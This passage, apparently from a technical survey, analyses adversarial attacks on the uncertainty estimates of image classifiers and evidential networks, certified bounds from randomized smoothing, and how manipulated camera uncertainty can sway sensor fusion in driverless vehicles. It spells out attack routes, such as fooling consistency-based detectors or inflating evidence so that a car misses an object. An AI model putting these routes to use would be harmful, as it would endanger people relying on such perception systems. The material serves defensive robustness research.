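4. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies gives that answer, no perturbation with an $L_2$ length below $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the majority. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% agreement, for example, $R$ is 0.64. The guarantee covers the majority vote and not the original single-pass network.

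The table shows the share of familiar and unfamiliar images for which EvNet's majority vote was both correct and certified, after ordinary training and after three kinds of robust training.

| EvNet's training | σ = 0.1: familiar / unfamiliar | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.2% / 54.9% | 58.3% / 48.1% | 13.1% / 94.3% |
| With randomly noisy images | 58.9% / 92.9% | 56.6% / 74.4% | 63.9% / 85.6% |
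| With label attacks | 29.4% / 96.6% | 84.2% / 8.4% | 2.4% / 100.0% |
| With uncertainty attacks | 38.6% / 77.9% | 22.6% / 91.8% | 1.0% / 99.8% |

The two numbers in each cell need to be read together, because a detector that labels every image unfamiliar certifies 100% of the unfamiliar images and none of the familiar ones. No attack can change its output, but it is useless as a detector. EvNet at $\sigma = 0.5$ came close to this after training with label attacks. PriorNet had the opposite problem even with ordinary training, certifying every familiar image and no unfamiliar ones.

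A constant answer would average 50% across the two kinds of image. With ordinary training, EvNet averaged about 54% at every noise level. Across the three noise levels, it averaged 63%, 46% and 51% after training with label attacks, and 58%, 57% and 50% after training with uncertainty attacks. Neither kind of adversarial training made detection reliably better on both kinds of image. It mostly shifted errors from one kind to the other.

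Training with noise did much better, at 76%, 66% and 75%. The average improved at every noise level, although, as Kopetzki and colleagues stress, a gap remained between familiar and unfamiliar images. Part of the improvement probably has nothing to do with attacks. A noise level of 0.5 is half the full pixel range, and a network that has never seen such noise will reasonably treat it as unfamiliar, a handicap that training with noise removes.

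Certificates can also guarantee wrong answers. With ordinary training, EvNet's majority vote classified 43.0% of familiar images as unfamiliar at $\sigma = 0.1$, with a certificate that no perturbation within the radius would correct the error. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the rate of these certified errors was 82.8%, with an average certified radius of 0.52. Noise training reduced the rate to 34.2% at $\sigma = 0.5$ but hardly helped at the lower noise levels.

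Kopetzki and colleagues ended the first version of their paper by asking how to protect both kinds of image at once. In the 2021 version, they report that adversarial training has only a minor effect but that median smoothing significantly increases robustness. Median smoothing computes the uncertainty for many noisy copies of an image and reports the median. A perturbation of length $r$ can move that median only between the $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantiles of the clean image's noisy values. For $r = \sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. This range can still be wide if the noisy values vary a lot. Using 100 noisy copies also requires 100 passes per image, whereas the main attraction of evidential networks was that they need only one.

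### What vacuity measures on clean data

Although $S$ is called "total evidence", the loss function of Sensoy and colleagues does not make it a count of anything, such as similar examples the network has seen, even without an attacker.

When an input always has the same training label, the main loss keeps falling as the evidence for that class grows, and the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes. The best value of $S$ is therefore infinite, whether the training set contains ten such examples or ten million. In practice, the evidence stays finite because training stops and the network's weights have to fit many inputs at once.

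For ambiguous inputs, the penalty decides the answer. Suppose that half of the training labels for some shape are 1 and the other half are 7, and that the network has only these two classes. By symmetry, it gives each class the same evidence $e$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the average loss per example is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(3+2e)} + \lambda\left[\ln(1+e) - \frac{e}{1+e}\right]$$

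The number of examples does not appear in this formula, because the main loss and the penalty both grow in proportion to it. With $\lambda = 1$, the value Sensoy and colleagues reach after ten rounds of training, the minimum is at $e \approx 0.12$ and the vacuity is 0.89. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the minimum is at $e \approx 24$ and the vacuity is 0.04. A network trained on a million examples of this shape could therefore still give a vacuity near one or near zero, depending on the designer's choice of $\lambda$.

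Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made the general version of this argument in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), showing that the proposed loss functions do not reward a network for representing its lack of knowledge faithfully. Shen, Ryu and colleagues sharpened the argument in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), and argued that evidential networks are better understood as out-of-distribution detectors.

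Experiments on clean images agree with the calculation. Yoon and Kim trained an ordinary evidential network on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, then tested it on images of clothing. Its uncertainty for the ambiguous digits overlapped substantially with that for the clothing, and even some clear digits got high uncertainty.

Defenders of evidential networks can reply that a useful ranking does not require a faithful count. On clean data, EvNet separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUC-PR of 80%, where guessing would give about 28%, and Shen and colleagues accept that the networks can perform well on such tasks. Yoon and Kim offer a different reply, which is to change the distribution. They blame the Dirichlet, which cannot express "either a 1 or a 7, but nothing in between". Their flexible Dirichlet is a mixture,

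$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha + \tau\,\mathbf{e}_k)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_k$ is a vector with a 1 for class $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and the network also outputs the weights $p_k$ and the amount $\tau$ of extra evidence that each component assigns to its class. The distribution can then peak at 1 and at 7 separately. They report that this separates the ambiguous digits from the clothing and that the epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows.

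The criticism removes one reason to expect evidential networks to be robust. Their vacuity comes from the same layers as the predicted class, and a penalty weight sets its scale, so it is a learned score like any other. If it measured an input's distance from the training data, an attacker would have to move the input closer to that data to lower it. The flexible version may give a better score on clean data, but it also runs in one deterministic pass, so an attacker can differentiate it just as easily.

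### Evidential detectors in 2026

New defences still use evidential uncertainty. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) uses it to detect adversarial images from cameras. It makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and runs them through an ordinary classifier. It then computes five measures of how unstable the results are, including how often the predicted class changes. A small evidential network takes these measures as input, assigns the image to one of six categories (clean or one of five types of attack) and reports the vacuity. In the paper's example, a driverless shuttle slows down or stops if the vacuity exceeds a threshold.

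On small ImageNet photographs, the AUC for telling attacked images from clean ones was 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD, and between 88% and 91% for patches, geometric distortions and changes to texture or context. Replacing the evidential network with a softmax layer lowered the overall AUC on these attacks from 92.1% to 85.8% and raised the calibration error from 1.6% to 4.4%.

Boughdiri and colleagues write that they trained the evidential network on clean images only, but a network trained on one of six categories cannot learn what evidence for the other five looks like. The training set must have included attacked images, or another part of the system must have produced the six-way results.

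All the attacks in the test, including stronger ones such as AutoAttack, aim to change the classifier's label, and none targets the five numbers or the vacuity. Boughdiri and colleagues criticise older softmax detectors because adaptive attacks can keep confidence high while causing mistakes, but AEGIS could have the same weakness. An attacker could optimise an image so that the classifier gives the same wrong class to many altered copies, much as Carlini and Wagner fooled many dropout patterns at once, and the class would then rarely change between copies. Two of the other numbers compare the classifier's internal features across the copies, and the attacker could add a term to keep those similar too. In the published algorithm, the evidential network takes only the five numbers as input, so an image that reproduces a clean image's values would get the same vacuity.

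## Training and certifying uncertainty estimates against attack

Adversarial training is the standard defence against label attacks. Each training step searches for the perturbation that raises the classification loss most, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

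Even if a ten-class network never changed its answer within the perturbation budget, an attacker could still lower its top confidence score from 0.95 to just above 0.1. The formula also does not cover out-of-distribution images, because they have no correct label.

In practice, adversarial training protects confidence better than this suggests. Its search for harmful perturbations pushes confidence in much the same directions as ACE, down for right answers and usually up for wrong ones, so the network is trained on something close to ACE. This may be why adversarial training helped the EfficientNet that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked at small step sizes, the ResNet50 that Emde and colleagues attacked, and Zeng and colleagues' ensembles. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* argues that defending against label attacks generally makes uncertainty estimates more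 trustworthy too.

The benefit depends on the training method. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, computes the classification loss on clean images only and adds a term that pulls the outputs for the attacked image towards those for the clean one. If the network is confidently wrong about the clean image, this term trains it to be confidently wrong under attack too. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* compared TRADES with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. TRADES was slightly more accurate under attack, at 52.9% against 51.6%, but it ranked a random wrong answer as less certain than a random right one only 93.0% of the time, against 97.5%. On clean images the figures were 79.9% and 86.8%.

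### Evidential adversarial training

The same paper introduced evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which trains an evidential network against changes to its Dirichlet parameters. It works with their logarithms, $\eta_k = \log\alpha_k$, and each training step has three parts:

1. Run the clean image through the network and record $\eta$.
2. Start from a random point within the budget and use several steps of PGD to find the perturbation that moves $\eta$ furthest, according to a distance $D$.
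3. Update the weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{EV} + \beta\, D(\eta, \eta^{adv})$.

The attacker in part 2 needs no label and counts a change in any direction. The first loss term, $\mathcal{L}_{EV}$, trains the network to classify clean images. It rewards a high expected probability $\alpha_y/S$ for the correct class and includes Sensoy and colleagues' penalty on evidence for wrong classes. The second term, which *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* calls robust evidence alignment, keeps the parameters for the attacked image close to those for the clean one.

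Because each $\eta_k$ is a logarithm, the total evidence $S$ changes by at most a factor of $e^\rho$ if no $\eta_k$ moves by more than $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, an attacker can at worst change parameters of (31, 1, 1) to (18.8, 1.65, 1.65), which lowers the probability of the leading class from 0.94 to 0.85 and raises the vacuity from 0.09 to 0.14. However, training does not guarantee any particular $\rho$ for a new image, because it only reduces the movement that PGD finds on the training images.

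### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two network sizes, four kinds of data augmentation and three training runs per setting. Four of the six competing methods were ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, each with and without adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights during training. The other two were IKL-AT, which uses a modified Kullback–Leibler divergence, and TRADES-EMFF, which combines evidence from several sets of features.

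The main uncertainty measure, AUGRC, is a relative of AURC. At each level of coverage it divides the number of accepted errors by all $n$ predictions instead of by the number accepted:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the first } i}{n}$$

For an error rate $e$, a random ranking gives an AUGRC of $e/2$ and a perfect ranking gives $e^2/2$. Lower is better, but a network can lower its AUGRC by making fewer mistakes, even if its ranking does not improve.

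The table shows results for a large network, WideResNet-34-10, trained on CIFAR-10 images with random squares masked out. AutoAttack runs several strong label attacks in turn, and PGD-100 takes 100 steps. The $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255, and AUGRC values are multiplied by 100.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, AutoAttack | AUGRC, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
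| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.4% | 52.1% | 3.1 | 12.2 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary with AWP | 82.7% | 52.7% | 3.9 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| TRADES | 85.6% | 53.3% | 3.3 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.4% | 56.4% | 3.6 | 11.2 | 13.4 |
| IKL-AT | 82.7% | 55.9% | 4.7 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 87.0% | 51.8% | 2.9 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| EV-AT | 87.4% | 56.5% | 2.6 | 10.4 | 13.1 |

EV-AT leads in every column. Under AutoAttack its AUGRC is 10.4, where ranking its predictions perfectly by uncertainty would give 9.5 at the same accuracy and ranking them randomly would give 21.8. Ordinary adversarial training comes even closer to its own optimum, with 12.2 against 11.5, so EV-AT beats it by making fewer errors, not by ranking them better. EV-AT also improves the ranking compared with the TRADES variants and IKL-AT.

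EV-AT kept its advantage at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, where its AUGRC, averaged over clean and attacked images, was 2.5 compared with 3.6 for IKL-AT. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, EV-AT raised clean accuracy from 51.1% to 54.2% but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 18.5% to 19.0%.

EV-AT still needs only one pass per image at test time, and its training takes about as long as IKL-AT's. But it is about eight points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary evidential network, which can get about 95% of them right.

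Attacks also sharply reduced the share of images a system could accept while keeping errors to 5% of accepted answers. Under AutoAttack, that share was 26% with TRADES-AWP, 23% with IKL-AT and 18% with TRADES-EMFF, all trained with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each image. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* reports a substantially higher share for EV-AT.

### What the attacks left out

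AutoAttack makes the uncertainty ranking look better than it is. For all seven methods, AUGRC is worse under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack. This includes EV-AT, although its accuracy is higher under PGD-100, at about 60%.

The likely reason is that standard AutoAttack keeps a perturbed image only if it fools the network, and otherwise returns the original. All the correct answers then come from clean images, on which the network tends to be confident. AutoAttack saves a perturbed image as soon as the network gets it wrong, often while the network is still unsure. PGD-100 instead perturbs every image. EV-AT ranks a wrong answer as less certain than a right one about 96% of the time under AutoAttack but only about 78% under PGD-100, as calculated from accuracy and AUGRC.

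The PGD-100 column also uses the entropy of the expected probabilities as the uncertainty score for every method. With this score, EV-AT leads TRADES-AWP by 0.3, compared with 0.75 under AutoAttack. With entropy, EV-AT's AUGRC on clean images is 2.85 instead of 2.64, so its other results seem to use a different score.

The reported attacks, PGD-20, PGD-100 and AutoAttack, are all designed to change the label, and none is designed to minimise EV-AT's own rejection score. An attack on that score could target the label and then the entropy, as PGD+ did against dropout and Bayesian networks, or only the entropy of an unfamiliar image. EV-AT's training attack may sometimes find such perturbations, but it searches for the largest change of any kind. It is unknown how far a dedicated attack could lower the entropy, or whether EV-AT would keep its advantage over the other methods.

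The training attacker may matter less than its design suggests. Replacing it with an ordinary label attack lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 71.3% and slightly improved AUGRC from 6.7 to 6.4, averaged over clean images and AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack targets the label, these results do not show which version would better resist an attack on the uncertainty.

Removing the alignment term had a much larger effect, cutting accuracy to 39% on clean images and 1% under AutoAttack. A network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images should do far better than 39%, so this network's training had probably stalled.

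A fusion system that uses total evidence $S$ has a further problem, because an attack can raise $S$ without changing the expected probabilities. Those probabilities are the softmax of $\eta$, which stays the same when every $\eta_k$ rises by the same amount. An attack that turns the Dirichlet parameters (2, 1, 1) into (20, 10, 10) leaves the leading class with a probability of 0.5 but lowers the vacuity from 0.75 to 0.075. A car that weighted its camera by $S$ would then give the attacked camera ten times as much weight. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and attacked probabilities, it is zero for this attack. EV-AT's modified divergence compares differences between pairs of outputs, so it seems to miss this change too. A plain $L_2$ distance between the two $\eta$ vectors would register the change, but it gave lower accuracy in the paper's comparison, 69.8% against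 71.5%. EV-AT's own rejection rule is unaffected because entropy depends only on the probabilities.

### Penalising evidence for the wrong class

In theory, the penalty on evidence for wrong classes should make an evidential network less certain when an attack adds such evidence. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, tested this on CIFAR-100 by training networks with exponential evidence and penalties of different strengths $\lambda$, then attacking them with FGSM. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low however strong the attack was. With a larger penalty, vacuity was higher on the attacked images, but the networks also classified fewer images correctly.

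The loss of accuracy comes from the way these networks learn. For one common evidential loss, the training signal that reaches the raw output $z_k$ is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{S}-\frac{y_k}{\alpha_k}\Big)\,g'(z_k)$$

where $g$ turns raw outputs into evidence. When a network has almost no evidence for any class, $g'$ is close to zero and the signal disappears, even though the label is available. Suppose a network with 100 classes gives a raw output of −5 for each of them. With exponential evidence, the signal for the correct class is about −0.007. An ordinary softmax network with equal outputs would get −0.99, about 150 times as much. The penalty pushes more training images into this region, and the network stops learning from them.

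At $\lambda = 1$, the standard evidential network reached only 34.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its expected calibration error was just 1.6% because it gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes and was usually wrong.

Adversarial training met the same obstacle. Pandey and colleagues trained on FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, about 13/255, and found that networks with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ struggled to learn and did poorly on attacked test images. Their remedy is an extra loss term, which applies when the raw output for the correct class $y$ is negative:

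$$-\frac{K}{S}\,z_y$$

Its gradient is $-K/S$, which is the negative of the vacuity, so the training signal is strongest when the network has no evidence. With this term, adversarial training worked again. Clean accuracy at $\lambda = 1$ rose to about 70%, although the calibration error was 26.4% because the network was now underconfident.

This fixes the learning problem but is weak evidence of robustness. Pandey and colleagues describe only FGSM attacks, and the high uncertainty that Sensoy and colleagues found under FGSM did not persist under PGD. The rapid growth of exponential evidence would also help an attacker who targeted vacuity.

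### Reducing the evidence when altered copies disagree

Both of these methods change how the network learns. In *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) proposed C-EDL, which works on an already trained evidential network. It makes several altered copies of an input, using changes that should not affect the correct answer, and runs each through the network. It then measures how much the results conflict and reduces the total evidence when the conflict is high.

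Averaging alone would not be enough, because it would not raise the vacuity when copies of an image receive conflicting evidence. Suppose a three-class network gives each of five copies of an attacked image 30 units of evidence, but not always for the same class. The average evidence still adds up to 30, so $S$ is 33 and the vacuity is 0.09, as low as if all five copies had agreed. If the method removes 80% of the evidence because of the conflict, $S$ falls to 9 and the vacuity rises to 0.33.

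Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) published the work under a new title, *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*. They report that the method cut the share of adversarial inputs the system accepted by up to about 90%, and the share of out-of-distribution inputs it accepted by up to about 55%, with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar data.

These are the best results over a range of tests, so typical gains are smaller. They also don't rule out the attack that threatens AEGIS, in which one perturbation makes every altered copy give the same wrong answer, so the method finds no conflict. This attack would probably need a larger perturbation, because it has to survive every alteration, and a defender mainly needs to know how much larger.

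### Certified bounds on a confidence score

A certificate covers every perturbation up to a stated size, so it doesn't depend on the strength of any particular attack. Randomized smoothing, which Kopetzki and colleagues used to certify yes-or-no decisions about familiar images, can also certify a confidence score. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out that a majority vote discards confidence. If 95% of the noisy copies of an image get the same label, the label has a large certified radius, even if each copy's score is only 0.51. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found very little relationship between the certified radius and the network's score.

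Their method therefore averages the scores. Let $\bar{h}(x)$ be the average softmax score of a class over many copies of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For any perturbed image $x'$ within an $L_2$ distance $R$ of $x$,

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}(x)) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)\ \le\ \bar{h}(x')\ \le\ \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}(x)) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The bounds hold for any network, because the noisy copies of $x$ and those of $x'$ overlap heavily. The worst case is a network that gives a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Real scores are seldom that extreme, so Kumar and colleagues tightened the bounds by using the whole distribution of scores. If $p_j$ is the share of noisy copies that score at least $s_j$, and $s_0 = 0$, then

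$$\bar{h}(x')\ \ge\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The upper bound has the same form. The table compares the two methods for an image whose noisy copies score 0.8 half the time and 1.0 the other half, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and unlimited samples. The average score is 0.9.

| Largest $L_2$ change | Range, from the average alone | Range, from the distribution |
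|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |

The lower bound protects against underconfidence attacks and the upper bound against overconfidence attacks. Kumar and colleagues derived both but tested only the lower bound. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distribution-based bound certified clearly more images than the simple bound, for example at a radius of 0.25.

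### The price of a certificate

The shares $p_j$ have a margin of error because they are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. This gives a margin of 0.006 and lowers the table's bound from 0.83 to 0.78. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), which concerns attacks on the random number generators used in smoothing, also reports that certifying a label at a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 samples.

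The margin also caps the certified radius. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a label has a certified radius of at most about 0.95, even if all the noisy copies agree. The cap is lower for a confidence score. If every noisy copy scores almost 1, the distribution-based bound guarantees an average score above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.63, above 0.7 up to 0.49, and above 0.9 up to 0.31.

These radii are small compared with the budgets in most attack experiments. Certifying that even a perfect score stays above 0.5 under every perturbation within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 would require noise with $\sigma$ of about 0.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 4.9 for a 224×224 photograph. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise would hide most of the picture. A certificate at $\sigma = 0.25$ covers some attacks that worked in earlier experiments, such as perturbations of length 0.2 against evidential networks, but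 it applies only to the smoothed network.

The noise also lowers accuracy on clean images, because the network has to classify noisy copies of them. This loss grows with $\sigma$, so a larger radius means more mistakes. Computation is another obstacle, since certifying every image from a camera that produces 30 a second, with 100,000 copies of each, would take three million passes a second. An engineer could instead certify a set of test images in advance, but the guarantee would then apply only to those images.

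### Certified calibration

Kumar and colleagues point out that their method for certifying confidence scores guarantees nothing about calibration, so a network that is confidently wrong can still have its confidence certified. Emde and colleagues addressed this by bounding how much an attacker can worsen calibration over a whole set of images.

For the Brier score of the predicted class, the worst case has a simple formula. Suppose a certificate guarantees that image $i$ keeps its predicted class and that its confidence stays between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The attacker does the most damage by moving every correct answer to its lower limit and every wrong one to its upper limit:

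$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{correct}} (1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\Big)$$

If a network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of four images and gets one wrong, its Brier score is 0.21 before the attack. With the limits of 0.83 and 0.97 from the table, the score can rise to at most 0.26. With the looser limits of 0.61 and 0.99, it can rise to at most 0.36.

The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because changing one image's confidence can move it into another bin, where it may cancel the error of other images. Emde and colleagues formulated the worst case as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it approximately. An approximate solution can underestimate the worst case, so their result is an estimate, not a guarantee. They also trained networks on calibration attacks, which improved calibration under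 attack but does not by itself provide a certificate.

Both measures describe averages, so in the four-image example the bound of 0.26 allows the one wrong answer to reach a confidence of 0.97. To limit its confidence in the answer for a single camera image, a system would need the upper bound for that image, which Kumar and colleagues did not test.

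## What a manipulated estimate does to a fused decision

A certificate limits how far an attacker can move one network's confidence. The damage an attacker can do within that limit depends on the formula that turns each sensor's uncertainty into a fusion weight, which is that sensor's share of the combined decision. With some formulas, a small change in uncertainty gives one sensor almost complete control, while with others it barely changes the weights.

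### Rules that turn uncertainty into weights

The simplest rules take a weighted average. If sensor $i$ gives a probability $p_i$ that an object is present, the fused probability is

$$p = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Inverse-variance weighting sets $w_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ could be the predictive variance of an ensemble or of dropout passes. This gives the most precise average if the sensors' errors are independent and unbiased and the variances are correct. An attacker can bias the camera's errors and make its variance wrong at the same time.

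Entropy weighting uses one minus the normalised entropy:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{H(p_i)}{\ln K}$$

With $K$ classes, the entropy is at most $\ln K$, so the weight lies between 0 (no idea) and 1 (certain).

Evidential networks can pool their Dirichlet parameters by adding them, $\alpha_k = \sum_i \alpha_k^{(i)}$. The fused probability $\alpha_k/S$ is then an average of the sensors' probabilities, weighted by each sensor's total evidence $S^{(i)}$.

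Dempster's rule, from a theory of evidence known as Dempster–Shafer theory, also combines evidence but treats disagreement differently. It converts each sensor's evidence into a belief $b_k = e_k/S$ for each class and the vacuity $u = K/S$. It then combines two sensors as follows:

$$b_k = \frac{b_k^1 b_k^2 + b_k^1 u^2 + b_k^2 u^1}{1-M}, \qquad u = \frac{u^1 u^2}{1-M}, \qquad M = \sum_{i\neq j} b_i^1 b_j^2$$

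The superscripts number the sensors, and $M$ measures how much the sensors conflict. Han and Zhang (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, used this rule to combine evidential networks, one for each input stream, or "view". An extended version by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion*, claims robustness to possible noise or corruption. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) applies the same rule to a drone detector with several sensors.

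### A clean lidar and an attacked camera

Suppose a clean lidar gives "object present" a probability of 0.9 with a variance of $10^{-2}$. An attacker makes the camera network miss the object, so it gives a probability of 0.01, and also lowers its variance to $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-4}$. These inputs are illustrative, but the two camera variances are about what Ledda and colleagues reached when they attacked an ensemble and a dropout network.

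With inverse-variance weighting and a camera variance of $10^{-6}$, the lidar's weight is 100 and the camera's is 1,000,000:

$$p = \frac{100 \times 0.9 + 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01}{1{,}000{,}100} = 0.010$$

With a camera variance of $10^{-4}$, the camera's weight is only 10,000, but the result is still 0.019.

Entropy weighting gives the lidar a weight of 0.53 and the camera 0.92, so the fused probability is 0.34. For the evidential version, suppose the lidar's Dirichlet parameters are (9, 1) and the camera's are (1, 99), which give the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. Adding them gives (10, 100) and a fused probability of 0.09.

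The table compares these results with an unweighted average. The last column shows the lowest fused probability the attacker could reach by changing only the camera's output.

| Rule | Fused probability | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Entropy weights | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Pooled Dirichlet parameters | 0.09 | 0 |
| Inverse variance, camera variance $10^{-4}$ | 0.019 | 0 |
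| Inverse variance, camera variance $10^{-6}$ | 0.010 | 0 |

Whether the weighting rule limits a manipulated estimate's effect therefore matters more than how far the attacker can push the estimate. The dropout network's variance is a hundred times larger than the ensemble's, but under inverse-variance weighting the car misses the object with either one. Entropy weighting limits the damage even when a camera reports complete certainty.

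The limit does not correct the decision in this example, since the fused probability of 0.34 is still below one half, but it lets other sensors raise that probability. A radar that also gives 0.9, with the same weight as the lidar, would raise it to 0.49, and another such sensor would raise it to 0.57. Under inverse-variance weighting with a camera variance of $10^{-6}$, the fused probability stays at 0.010 in both cases.

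An engineer could also limit inverse-variance weighting by setting a minimum variance of $10^{-2}$. The lidar and the camera would then count equally, and the fused probability would be 0.46. But a good camera would also lose influence. If the lidar wrongly gives 0.1 and the camera correctly gives 0.99 with a variance of $10^{-4}$, the fused probability is 0.98 without the limit and 0.55 with it.

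### Conflicting evidence under Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule looks more cautious because it measures conflict explicitly. Rewriting it in terms of evidence shows otherwise. Since $e_k = K b_k/u$, the factor $1-M$ cancels, leaving

$$e_k = e_k^1 + e_k^2 + \frac{e_k^1\, e_k^2}{K}$$

The fused evidence is the sum of the two sensors' evidence plus a bonus for classes that both support, with no penalty for conflict. In the example, the lidar has 8 units of evidence for "present" and the camera has 98 for "absent", so the fused parameters are (9, 99) and the probability of "present" is 0.083. The fused vacuity is 0.019, compared with 0.2 for the lidar and 0.02 for the camera, so the output is more certain than either sensor even though they contradict each other.

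*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* notes that the fusion rule becomes unstable as the conflict approaches 1. Suppose the camera has 98 units of evidence for "absent" and the other sensor has 98 for "present". The conflict is 0.96 and the fused probability of each class is 0.50. If an attacker raises the camera's evidence to 980 units, the camera's probability for "absent" rises only from 0.990 to 0.999, but the fused probability of "present" falls from 0.50 to 0.09. If the network has an exponential output layer, the attacker needs to raise one raw output by only 2.3 to do this.

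*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a related weakness, Zadeh's paradox, as a reason Dempster's rule can be overconfident when inputs conflict. In the classic example, one source gives a belief of 0.99 to class A, another gives 0.99 to class B, and both give the remaining 0.01 to class C. The rule assigns all the belief to C, the only class that both sources support at all. The effect is weaker in evidential networks because their vacuity is never zero. With 1,000 units of evidence per sensor, split in these proportions, C gets a fused probability of about 3%. With 100,000 units each, it gets 63%. To produce this effect, an attacker would need to inflate the evidence of both sensors.

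### Reducing the influence of a correct sensor

An upper limit on weights does nothing against an underconfidence attack. Suppose the camera correctly detects an object that the lidar misses. The camera gives a probability of 0.95 and the lidar gives 0.2, so entropy weighting produces a fused probability of 0.74. If an attacker lowers the camera's probability to 0.55, the camera still predicts "present", but its weight falls from 0.71 to less than 0.01 and the fused probability drops to 0.21.

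Part of this damage comes from the lower probability itself, since even an unweighted average would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.38 and changed the decision. The weights add to the damage by removing almost all of the camera's remaining influence.

An attacker can also change the fused decision by raising an ensemble's variance. Suppose five camera networks all give an object a probability of about 0.99, with a variance of $10^{-4}$, while a lidar wrongly gives 0.2 with a variance of $10^{-2}$. Inverse-variance weighting gives a fused probability of 0.98. If the attacker flips one of the five networks to 0.01, the camera average is still 0.79, but the variance rises to 0.15 and the fused probability falls to 0.24, even though four of the networks still detect the object. Limiting this attack requires a lower bound on the weights as well as an upper one.

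### UNO's deviation ratio

Published systems differ in how much their rules limit. Tian, Cheung and colleagues (2019), in *UNO*, combined a colour camera and a depth sensor to label every pixel of a scene. They wanted a sensor's influence to shrink when weather or noise made its input unlike the training images. For each uncertainty measure, such as entropy, they computed a deviation ratio:

$$\delta = \frac{\mu_{train}}{\max(0,\ \mu_{test} - \mu_{train} - \sigma_{train}) + \mu_{train}}$$

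Here $\mu_{test}$ is the average uncertainty over the pixels of the current image, and $\mu_{train}$ and $\sigma_{train}$ are the mean and standard deviation on the training set. The system multiplies the sensor's logits by the smallest ratio over all its measures. If the average entropy is 0.1 in training with a standard deviation of 0.05, and fog raises it to 0.55, the ratio is 0.2. A probability of 0.99 then falls to 0.71.

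The ratio never exceeds 1, so an attacker who lowers the uncertainty cannot make the camera count for more than it does on a clear day. They can only undo the softening. The final step limits the damage further. UNO combines the sensors with a "noisy-or", which scores each class by the probability that at least one sensor is right about it:

$$I_k = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - p_{i,k}\big), \qquad p_k = \frac{I_k}{\sum_j I_j}$$

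For the clean lidar and the attacked camera, the noisy-or gives "present" a probability of 0.476, and a camera that reported complete certainty would only lower it to 0.474. Multiplying the probabilities, a common alternative, gives 0.083. In the fog example, with the camera's 0.01 softened to 0.29, the noisy-or gives 0.56. An attacker who hides the camera's uncertainty brings this back down to 0.476, a small change but enough to change the answer.

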